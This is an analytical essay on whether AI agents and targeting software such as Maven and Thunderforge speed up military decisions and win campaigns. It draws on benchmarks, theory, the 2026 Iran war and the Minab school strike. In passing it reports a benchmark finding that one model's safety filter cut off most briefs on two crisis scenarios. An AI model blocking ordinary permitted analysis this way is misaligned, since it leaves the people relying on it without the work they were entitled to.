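In November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave two examples of AI agents saving time, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI agent is a program that carries out several steps of a task by itself. One that his team built cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another cut a reporting process for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

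These are the developer's own figures, and the 100 hours may be the combined labour of several people. If ten people each worked ten hours at the same time, the old process took ten hours from start to finish, so the agent can't have produced the result 85 hours sooner.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents for intelligence and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Commanders still make every targeting decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be decision-making and predictive targeting. The department's announcement contains no trial results, and "within seconds" refers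 only to the time until the options appear.

Not everyone thinks agents are ready for this. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This objection is weaker for agents that pass the hard calculations to other software. A Pentagon intelligence security official raised a more practical problem, telling the outlet that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge.

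### Thunderforge and the two-year plan

A US plan for a war across a whole region can take up to two years to write, and small changes can take months, according to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). Scale holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command are testing it.

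Thunderforge is mainly meant to speed up simulation. The Pentagon has hundreds of models of combat and supply, but only specialists can run them. A run can take days, and other planners find the results hard to interpret. With Thunderforge, a planner would type a question in plain English, and AI agents would run the simulation, write up the results and run it again with different assumptions. One of the first models in the system, SAFE-SiM, covers everything from the seabed to space and runs faster than real time.

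Scale AI, which sells the system, expects it to let planners test a course of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months. Even if that projection is right, the effect on a plan that takes two years to write could be modest. If simulation takes eight weeks, cutting it to two days would shorten the process by about 7 per cent. Commanders would still have to agree on aims, compete for forces and take the plan to the defense secretary for review.

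The better argument for Thunderforge is that it could let staff test plans in a crisis. Scale says simulation takes so long that it is often the first step staff drop when time is short. If a run took one night, they could keep it, though the plan wouldn't be ready any sooner.

### How good are the plans?

Published experiments with language-model planners give more detail, but several are tactical. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan an attack across a river in the video game *StarCraft II*, which the US Army Research Laboratory had modified to represent tanks, infantry and aircraft. The software gave each of 16 friendly units a single command at the start. It drafted a plan in seconds, and a person could refine it within a few minutes.

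The researchers compared the results with those of a human expert who controlled the same force by mouse throughout the game. The best version of the software, which received scripted advice on which enemy units to attack, scored 3.4 per cent lower on average. It also lost more of its own units than the expert did, perhaps because it couldn't change its orders during the fight. The enemy mostly held fixed positions. The experiment shows that the software was quick, but not how much time it would save, because no staff planned the same attack.

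The planner in *IFPV* (2026) divides the work among several agents and tests their plans in a simulated battle. Its missions succeeded 19.4 per cent more often than those of a language model that wrote its plan in one step. This is an improvement over an earlier kind of software, but it does not show how either compares with a human staff.

The most useful evidence on operational planning comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what problem it has to solve before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and wrote a brief. Another model then checked the brief against a list of points written by military planners. The lists contained 1,257 points across ten scenarios.

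In one scenario, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. He has also told the military to prepare plans for regime change, which he may approve later. A good brief has to make clear that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would make the protective mission look like the start of an invasion. None of the facts is hard to find, but the model has to work out why they matter together.

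The best model got 62 per cent of the items right, counting both the points it made and the mistakes it avoided. Across the models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points stated outright in a document, 49 per cent of those that meant combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those the model had to infer. The models were good at listing the limits on an operation (72 per cent) but poor at identifying what the commander would need to know for later decisions (31 per cent). Every brief contained three to five of the mistakes on the planners' list.

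About six in ten of the missed points were plain omissions. A commander can't find an omission by reading the brief, so someone has to go back to the documents, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save. One model's safety filter also cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another, so a staff relying on that model would have had to start again.

The 62 per cent is hard to judge because the study has no human score to compare it with. Four planners who graded a sample agreed with one another only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so a human staff might well fall short of the full list too. The models also worked from a single prompt with a 3,000-word limit, and a system of several agents might do better. Three of the four authors work for Scale, which deserves some credit for publishing results that don't fit well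 with its sales pitch.

| System or test | Task | Comparison | Time saved | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Plans for a whole region | Current planning process | Projected: hours or days to test a plan, instead of weeks or months | Still in testing |
| Agent Network | Turning intelligence into options | Current targeting process | Options promised "within seconds" | No trial results in the announcement |
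| Goecks and Waytowich | River crossing in a video game | Human expert playing live | Draft in seconds; no staff time to compare | 3.4% below the expert, with heavier losses |
| *IFPV* | Sequences of tactical actions | One-step language model | No comparison with people | 19.4% higher mission success |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Mission analysis | Planners' checklist | Not measured | Best model 62% right |

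### Why cheap prediction may not speed up judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a reason to expect decision times to shrink less at the higher levels of war. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier. Prediction here means using data to fill in missing information, and judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. A prediction is useful only once someone has decided what to do about it, so easier prediction makes judgement more valuable.

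Suppose software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a convoy is carrying missiles. Let B be the benefit of hitting a missile convoy and C the harm of hitting an innocent one. A strike is worthwhile if the probability is greater than C / (B + C). Two leaders who accept the same estimate can therefore disagree about whether to strike. One who considers the harm equal to the benefit should strike at anything over 50 per cent, while one who considers the harm nine times greater should wait for 90 per cent.

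If the software could raise its estimate to 95 per cent, both leaders would strike. Better prediction can therefore end arguments in which everyone would agree if they were sure of the facts, but it can't settle a disagreement over whether to strike a bridge that every government knows is empty.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are good and people agree on what they want. If so, how much it helps depends more on the task than on the level of war. Operational planning, for example, includes both calculating how much fuel a corps needs and choosing which city it should take first. Software may calculate the fuel quickly if the stock reports are accurate, but choosing the city means weighing competing aims with poor information about the enemy. A headquarters could therefore do some of its work much faster and still take almost as long to finish a plan.

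Language models have weakened one part of this argument. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that agents can interpret radio transcripts, imagery notes and intelligence reports together, set their own intermediate goals and decide when to ask a person for help. Earlier systems needed people for much of this. The low inference scores in *MA-Bench* suggest that agents don't yet do these things reliably, but the scores may well improve.

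Even a perfect score on *MA-Bench* would not refute Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point. In *MA-Bench*, "judgement" means noticing something that experts agree is important, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay use it to mean deciding what a country wants and what it will give up to get it, which can't be scored against a checklist.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), arguing that machine learning works by induction, or generalising from past cases, while command needs abduction, or finding the best explanation for an incomplete and perhaps unique situation. If an enemy brigade stops short of a river, it may have run out of fuel, be waiting for bridging equipment or be setting a trap. A commander can't tell which is true this time by counting why earlier brigades stopped.

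They also contrast war with games, which have fixed rules and can produce endless practice data. In the *StarCraft II* river crossing, the software gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units destroyed. No one can set such scores for a real campaign, because the value of destroying a brigade depends on what the enemy government does next. Campaigns also provide less practice data, since a battle manager can practise hundreds of similar problems but a campaign like the Gulf War happened only once.

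This is a strong argument against letting software choose strategy, but a weaker one about speed. Human leaders also have few comparable wars to learn from, so the lack of data doesn't show that they would choose better than a machine. Software can also save time without commanding, by preparing material for the commander. Hunter and Bowen apply their argument to tactical command too, so it doesn't predict that the lower levels will be fast and the higher ones slow.

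Scale AI argues the opposite and promises faster decisions at "every echelon of command". Its paper compares this advantage to making three chess moves for every one by the opponent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a report for a Pentagon information centre, also describes a shift towards integrated systems for strategic, operational and tactical use.

The chess comparison fails where forces have to move, because a headquarters that writes three plans while its enemy writes one still has to wait weeks for a division to cross an ocean. But Scale is right that staff spend much of their planning time gathering and combining information, as Central Command's planners did before they linked their operations and supply data.

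The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Scale leaves certain points to the commander alone, such as signalling intent and authorising action, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory is consistent with software speeding up the work around those points. Their real disagreement is about how time at the higher levels is divided between preparation and judgement. No one has published a breakdown of a campaign plan as detailed as the timetable for an air tasking order, so the question remains unsettled.

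### What leaders do with faster staff work

None of these trials measured how long a president or cabinet takes to decide. The best evidence on that comes from past decisions, when staff work was slower but the problem was similar.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, submitted his assessment of the war on 30 August 2009. President Barack Obama announced 30,000 more troops on 1 December, 93 days later. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained that the military had given him only one real option, and he kept asking for others. He and his advisers argued about whether the aim was to defeat the Taliban or only weaken them.

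If planners in this review had been able to work out the cost of each new option overnight, Obama might have decided in October. Or he might have asked for ten more options, since each would have taken so little time to analyze. The argument about the Taliban would have taken as long either way, unless the extra analysis had changed someone's mind.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows that when a question is mainly factual, more analysis can leave a leader better informed about the uncertainty without removing it. In early 2011, officials gave Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranging from roughly 40 to 95 per cent. A fresh team of analysts reviewed the evidence and produced more estimates, but no agreement. Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid anyway.

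These two decisions by one president can't support a general rule, but they suggest that faster staff work brings a decision forward when the leader is waiting for the staff. When the leader is waiting for an ally, a parliamentary vote or agreement among advisers, faster staff work is more likely to produce extra options than an earlier decision. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba also fits this pattern, because his advisers used the available time to move away from their first preference.

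AI may also leave leaders less time to decide, whether or not it helps them do so. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, warns that such systems can speed up commitment and "compress opportunities for political intervention". If an enemy's missile units can move and fire in an hour instead of a day, a president has 23 fewer hours to choose a response. In a timeline, this shorter deadline may look like decision compression even though the president hasn't become any quicker at deciding.

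Software may also narrow the options before a leader sees them. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI filters both the information and the options that reach commanders. Both articles are opinion pieces without data, but the concern is reasonable. Scale expects its agents to run up to hundreds of thousands of variations and show planners a selection. A physics-based simulation can rank plans by fuel, range and losses, but it is much less able to rank them by whether an enemy government will see a way to back down. The plan a president most needs might therefore never reach the shortlist.

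### Three claims about merging levels

Predictions that the levels of war will merge are older than today's AI. In *Future Battle* (1992), the US Army officer Douglas Macgregor argued that long-range weapons, better sensors and faster communications would leave no room for three separate layers of command. In *The Strategic Corporal* (1999), General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, imagined a young corporal whose squad faced an angry crowd while a television crew filmed. The corporal's next order could affect the whole mission and his country's reputation.

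Recent writing makes similar claims about shared software. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), an officer of the 4th Infantry Division describes a common store of data "accessible from all Echelons". According to CSIS, Palantir lists planning as well as target management among the functions of its Maven system.

"Merging" can mean three things here, and none of them by itself implies that every level decides at the same speed.

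**Tactical acts have strategic effects.** Krulak made this point, and the 1991 bombing of the Al Firdos bunker had already shown it. It is also part of James Johnson's objection to leaving engagements to machines. But it is about the consequences of a decision, not how long the decision takes. If anything, it is a reason for the corporal to slow down. Krulak's answer was to train junior leaders better and trust them more, which keeps the decision with the person on the spot.

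**Leaders can direct tactics from far away.** *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who watched drone video of a single house for two hours, then personally ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. Communications made this possible, and AI could bring such a general many more targets to consider. But his involvement made a tactical decision wait for a senior officer, and it took two hours he could have spent on the campaign.

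**One platform serves every level.** This comes closest to implying equal speed, because everyone can see the same information at once. Colonels no longer have to wait for a captain's report to pass through three headquarters. But someone still has to interpret the information. The officer Osborn interviewed said that his division's commander now gets the "rawest" data, so the commander may have to do some of the sorting that staff used to do.

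A platform could even save the same amount of time at every level and still widen the ratio between their decision times. Suppose it removes one hour of waiting for information. A strike that took 70 minutes would then take ten, making it seven times faster. An air tasking order that took 72 hours would still take 71, and a president who took six days to decide on a blockade would decide only an hour sooner.

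## Does striking targets faster win campaigns?

The two main arguments that faster strikes win campaigns both have some merit, but a campaign's length depends largely on things that faster strikes don't change. The first argument, from John Boyd, is that a faster decision loop leaves the opponent too confused to fight as a coordinated force. The second is that a quicker force can hit targets that appear only for a few minutes.

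### Acting inside the enemy's decision cycle

Boyd extended his loop from fighter pilots to whole armies, and the German invasion of France in 1940 was one of his main examples. On 13 May, German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan. French commanders began organising a counterattack with tanks that evening, but it didn't start until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. A week later the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. French headquarters had kept issuing orders for situations that had already changed. Boyd thought this confusion mattered more than the losses, because it can stop an army from functioning even when most of its weapons are intact.

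The US Air Force applies the same reasoning to bombing. Under its 2025 doctrine, commanders should "operate and execute inside the enemy's decision cycle", according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, a legal scholar's analysis of the 2026 war. The preferred method is to attack leaders, headquarters, radars and combat units all at once, so that the enemy can't adapt to one loss before it suffers the next. In January 1991 the coalition struck more than 50 targets in Iraq in the first 90 minutes and more than 150 in the first 24 hours.

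The decision loop that matters here is that of a headquarters or a government, which takes hours or days. The Germans at Sedan gained their advantage by deciding quickly where a whole corps should go next. If their tank crews had fired twice as fast, they would have won more duels, but French generals would have been no more confused. A 20-second kill chain therefore supports Boyd's argument only if many quick strikes together force the enemy's commanders to respond.

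One argument for striking faster is that some targets are exposed only briefly. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), US Army officer Matthew Fecteau gives the example of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, which fired and drove off before US forces could strike them. The Air Force's post-war survey couldn't confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any of them.

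Against targets that soon move, faster decisions help only if they let the strike arrive before the target leaves. Suppose a mobile launcher stays put for ten minutes after firing, and the nearest aircraft needs five minutes to reach it. If detection and approval take 20 minutes, the aircraft arrives 15 minutes late. If they take six minutes, it is still a minute late, so the time saved makes no difference. If they take 20 seconds, it arrives with more than four minutes to spare, and cutting them further to two seconds would add almost no benefit.

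### The bottleneck

The 72-hour air tasking cycle takes up most of the time needed for a planned strike. With 20 minutes for the engagement, the whole process takes 4,340 minutes. Cutting the engagement to 20 seconds would save 19 minutes and 40 seconds, or 0.45 per cent of the total, and even an instant engagement would save only 0.46 per cent.

Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If better scheduling software cut the tasking cycle to about 53 hours, it would save 19 hours, nearly 60 times as much as the faster engagement saves.

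If anything, this calculation overstates the benefit of a faster kill chain. In a planned strike, staff have already chosen the target, the weapon and the time of attack, so there may be no 20-minute decision left to shorten.

Faster decisions can shorten dynamic strikes considerably because these strikes don't wait for the planning cycle. If an aircraft on patrol needs ten minutes to reach a target after a 20-minute decision, the strike takes half an hour. With a 20-second decision, it takes just over ten minutes, a saving of almost two-thirds. How much a faster kill chain helps a campaign therefore depends on how many of its strikes are dynamic.

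### Good targets run out, and damage takes time to work

A force that can hit 2,000 targets a day gains little from that capacity if only 500 are worth hitting. Commanders normally strike the most valuable targets first, so the five-hundredth probably matters much less than the first.

Striking quickly can also make it harder to force a government to give in. The attacker bargains with the threat of further damage, and carrying out that threat uses it up. Just Security argues that the killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first night of the 2026 war used up the United States' greatest leverage before any bargaining began. Governments take days or weeks to decide on concessions, so a very fast campaign can hit its best targets before the other side has had time to respond.

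Damage also takes time to have an effect. In the Second World War, Allied bombers badly damaged the factories at Schweinfurt that made most of Germany's ball bearings. The Germans had stockpiles, could buy bearings abroad and redesigned machines to need fewer of them, so arms production kept rising through 1944. Repeated attacks on oil and transport did eventually hurt the German war economy. Suppose the ball-bearing stockpile alone would last 60 days. Bombing the factories on the first day of a campaign instead of the third would bring the shortage forward from day 63 to day 61.

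### Two earlier tests: Iraqi leaders and Gaza

The US attempts to kill Iraq's leaders in 2003 were fast for their time. Before dawn on 20 March, two F-117 aircraft and about 40 cruise missiles hit Dora Farms, an estate near Baghdad, hours after an informant reported that Saddam Hussein was there. On 7 April, a B-1 bomber already in the air struck a building in Baghdad's Mansour district about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates.

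Saddam survived both attacks. In *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch found that all 50 strikes the US acknowledged against Iraqi leaders had missed their intended targets, and that some had killed civilians. Many of the strikes relied on signals from satellite phones, which located a person only to within about 100 metres, an error that faster decisions would not have reduced.

US Air Force doctrine is more favorable about these attacks, according to Just Security, crediting the early strikes on Iraq's leadership and security infrastructure with enabling "a swifter interdiction operation" against the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops. The bombs may well have disrupted Iraqi command without killing anyone on the list. But US ground forces were already advancing and entered central Baghdad within three weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the air strikes caused.

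Israel's war in Gaza is a clearer test of throughput. The Israeli military uses an AI system called the Gospel to propose buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that its AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 11-day conflict of 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. If both figures are right, output rose about 730-fold. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israel said it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days.

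Israel's aims were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing power and to free the hostages. The war lasted two years, and Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 dead by the ceasefire of October 2025. Hamas had lost most of its senior commanders, but its gunmen were back on the streets of the areas Israel had left. Negotiated exchanges freed most of the hostages who came home alive. An Israeli ground patrol killed Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024 after encountering him by chance.

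None of this proves that the war would have gone the same way with fewer targets. But Israel had ended its shortage of targets, and the war didn't end quickly. Israel still faced an enemy in tunnels who would not surrender and a disagreement over who should govern Gaza.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US part, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest test so far of AI-assisted targeting against another state. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

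Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that by 8 April the White House claimed to have struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The claimed total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the arms industry. This breakdown doesn't separate planned strikes from dynamic ones, so it can't show how often a faster kill chain could have mattered.

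| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, first day, 1991 | More than 150 | 150 | A ground offensive freed Kuwait six weeks later |
| Gaza, first 35 days, 2023 | About 15,000 | About 430 | Ceasefire after two years |
| Iran, first day, 2026 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Iran named a new leader and kept fighting |
| Iran, first 38 days, 2026 | More than 13,000 | About 340 | No settlement by early December |

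The comparison is rough, because one military may count a whole base as a target and another may count each building. AI also doesn't explain all of the difference between 1991 and 2026. Most bombs in 1991 were unguided, while a single aircraft can now hit several targets with guided ones. Planners had also chosen the first day's targets in Iran before the war began. The 86-second figure therefore depends on how many aircraft and missiles the US had ready, and very little on how quickly anyone made decisions.

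The pace soon fell. If 1,000 of the 13,000 targets were hit on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 324 each. Just Security explains that munitions, flights and crews limit how long a force can keep up the opening rate, and that the shock fades as the rate drops.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System was central to the planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested routes and munitions, according to Klare. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

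Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven at the time. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, by the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi, describes Claude as a late addition that coordinated Maven's other programs but didn't recommend targets itself. Carchidi says that his picture of the system is partly speculative and that only some of its components are AI.

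The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of planning times, citing anonymous officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven. This saved a lot of time, but on one stage of a plan that the US could prepare before choosing when to start the war.

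Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to strike all 13,000 targets. A Pentagon spokesperson said classified use of the system rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of how people had used it. We therefore don't know how many of the 13,000 targets the US would have hit without Maven.

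Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Klare. This is very close to Boyd's argument, and the opening night seems to support it. Just Security agrees that the first phase took place inside Iran's OODA loop, but says the advantage quickly faded because no follow-on operation was ready to exploit it. The 2026 campaign had no army to follow the bombing as in 1991, when coalition aircraft also bombed for 38 days and an army then drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in about 100 hours.

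Iran's most damaging reply also required little quick decision-making. Iran had spent years refining how it used cheap drones and missiles through allied groups in Yemen and Iraq, and it began using them on the first day. A government that has decided on its response in advance can carry it out even while its headquarters are in confusion.

### The closure of Hormuz and the state of the war

Iran's response centred on the Strait of Hormuz, the channel about 21 miles wide through which much of the world's traded oil leaves the Persian Gulf. Iran attacked and threatened ships there until insurance for the crossing effectively collapsed and hundreds of vessels were stuck in the Gulf. On 19 March, the US began a separate air campaign to reopen the strait. A naval escort operation in May paused after a day.

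Diplomacy moved more slowly than the bombing. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, and after talks in Pakistan failed, the US blockaded Iranian ports. President Donald Trump signed an initial deal on 17 June, 70 days after the ceasefire. Under the deal, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the US would let it sell oil freely (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026).

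The deal lasted about three weeks. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and two days later Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). He then reimposed the blockade, which undid the last US concession, according to ABC News' *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, 279 days after the first strikes, there was still no settlement. Iran's top security official said that day that the strait would stay closed until the US met all seven of Iran's conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The conditions include lifting the blockade and sanctions and releasing frozen Iranian assets. Trump had said on 1 December that he no longer needed an agreement, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. The same article reports an Iranian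 claim that the strait could reopen within two days if Washington accepted the conditions. If that is true, almost all of the delay comes from the decision to settle.

The Strait of Hormuz is not fully closed. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of oil a day in November, roughly 80 per cent of the pre-war level, and about two-thirds of that went through the strait in US-protected convoys. WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026) puts exports at roughly pre-war levels. But oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the war, and the shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels between 1 and 27 November. Iran and Oman have agreed in outline on a shipping corridor, but it had not taken effect when Gulf News' *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* reported on it in November.

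The fighting hasn't stopped either. WXXI News describes three Iranian attacks on US military targets in Bahrain within five days in November, after a lull of about two months. Even the lull is in doubt, because World Israel News' *US, Iran striking each other on a daily basis* (2026) cites NBC reporting that the two sides had been exchanging fire almost daily and that the Pentagon had kept quiet about most of its strikes.

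### Did the US win the wrong air war?

In *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, retired US Air Force colonel Maximilian Bremer and Stimson Center researcher Kelly Grieco argue that the US fought two air wars and won the less important one. They wrote the article in June, while negotiators were still finishing the initial deal.

In their account, the US won a "war of destruction" high above Iran. It gained air superiority over much of the country's south and west, sank much of the conventional navy and damaged Iran's missile and drone forces. Iran won a "war of disruption" close to the surface, where drones costing tens of thousands of dollars made the strait too dangerous for merchant ships. Iran was fighting for its survival and could tolerate devastation, while the US had less at stake and felt growing pressure from fuel prices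 and worried allies. They conclude that the campaign failed because it concentrated on the wrong war, and that more bombing wouldn't have helped.

Faster targeting was of limited use over the strait because Iranian attacks on nearby bases had pushed US carriers, stealth fighters and tankers back as far as Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. A Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so it can reach a tanker 15 kilometres off the Iranian coast in five minutes. A fighter 300 kilometres away, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, needs 20. Even if software assigned the fighter instantly, the fighter would arrive 15 minutes too late. Speed therefore mattered in the war of disruption only when armed aircraft or ships were close by, where saving a few minutes could decide whether the tanker was hit.

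Events since June have complicated the argument. Bremer and Grieco thought the US was badly placed to outlast Iran in a blockade, and cited intelligence assessments that Iran could last at least 90 to 120 days. By December the second blockade had run for more than 140 days. Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the government hadn't given in. The convoys have brought back much of the Gulf's oil trade. That weakens the claim that the US couldn't protect shipping, but supports Bremer and Grieco's view that doing so takes a constant presence close to the strait.

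The case for the campaign starts with its official military aims, which were to damage Iran's missile forces and arms production, its navy and security infrastructure, its support for allied armed groups and its nuclear programme. Talk of regime change came from political leaders, and reopening the strait became an aim only after Iran had closed it. Just Security criticises the war but accepts that US forces quickly won control of the air and substantially degraded Iran's military. It seems unfair to fault a bombing plan for failing at a task that politicians added later.

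By this standard, the results are good but incomplete. They are clearest against Iran's conventional navy and air defences. Iran lost many missiles and launchers, but in November it was still firing drones at Bahrain, and US jets were still attacking launch sites near the strait. Nobody has verified where much of its enriched uranium is, and doing so would take inspectors on the ground. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and is thought to be at least as hardline.

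The later aim was also foreseeable. Just Security reports that US military leaders had anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political decision-makers rejected the idea. Carchidi, in Forecast International, sees a broader problem: the operations were excellent, but no clear mechanism connected the targets to the war's aims. That mechanism could still have been missing even if Maven had produced a list of 26,000 targets.

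Striking quickly may have prevented a good deal of harm even though it didn't lead to a settlement. If the US had taken a week to hit its first 1,000 targets, Iran might have hidden more launchers, fired more missiles in the opening days and killed more people. To measure the benefit, we would need to know how Iran would have responded to a slower attack, and we can't learn that from one campaign.

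The other cases don't settle the question either, because the wars in Kuwait, Kosovo, Gaza and Iran differed in their aims, ground forces and enemies. The war in Iran does refute the stronger claim that speed is enough to win. The US hit its targets at a remarkable rate and Iran's leader died on the first night, but the two governments were no closer to agreement nine months later.

### The school at Minab

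On the first day of the campaign, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Accounts of the death toll differ:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Klare gives more than 170, most of them children.
- Forecast International gives at least 175.
- ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, or 182 in all.

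Iranian officials' figures for the toll ranged from 168 to 180. In March, a journalist who follows Iran said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that no one outside the government had confirmed them. In September, UN investigators also put the toll at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The bad data is much less disputed. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US target records still listed it that way. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017 at the latest. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to the Los Angeles Times, one US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The mistake was therefore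 years old by the time anyone put the site into Maven.

Some people conclude from this that neither AI nor speed was to blame. In March, US officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". Fecteau agrees in Global Security Review, blaming flawed intelligence and the fog of war, and says that people checked the target using satellite images. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

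Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, speaking anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, emphasised a series of smaller failures instead. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. Some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from that team reviewed the site. The Pentagon hasn't published the report, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gives to each failure.

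The two accounts can both be true. Old intelligence explains why the school was on the target list, while haste, misplaced trust in the software and staff cuts may explain why nobody removed it. It is unclear, though, whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have caught the mistake. Several layers of slower review, without AI, missed a similar error before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

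At a given error rate, striking more targets produces more mistakes. If one target file in 1,000 contains a mistake this serious, a campaign against 13,000 targets will hit 13 wrong places. A military that doubles its number of targets has to halve its error rate to keep the number of such mistakes constant. The Pentagon had instead cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians.

The UN investigators found in September that the US had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

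There was little reason to hurry over this target. Unlike a mobile Scud launcher, the school had stood in the same place for years. Planners wanted to hit the Guard's naval forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike on the first day. But because the US chose the date of the attack, it was not a reason to skip a check beforehand. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines old intelligence for signs that a target should be ruled out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

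## What happens when authority to fire is delegated in advance?

The US could have taken longer over its target at Minab, but a ship's captain who sees an unknown aircraft approaching may have only a few minutes, too little time to ask a president what to do. Governments therefore set conditions for firing in advance and authorise a subordinate, or a machine, to act when those conditions are met. This pre-delegation turns a slow strategic decision into one that a crew can carry out in seconds.

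### How rules of engagement delegate authority

Governments delegate this authority mainly through rules of engagement. *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey* (Doğru and Güçlüten, 2022) describes their purpose as keeping the military's use of force under political control. The rules normally preserve a right of self-defence against an attack (a "hostile act") and against the threat of an imminent attack ("hostile intent"). To act on hostile intent, a commander has to predict what someone else is about to do.

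Air defence crews also work under one of three weapons control settings, which a higher commander can change as the danger changes:

- **Weapons hold.** Crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- **Weapons tight.** Crews may also fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
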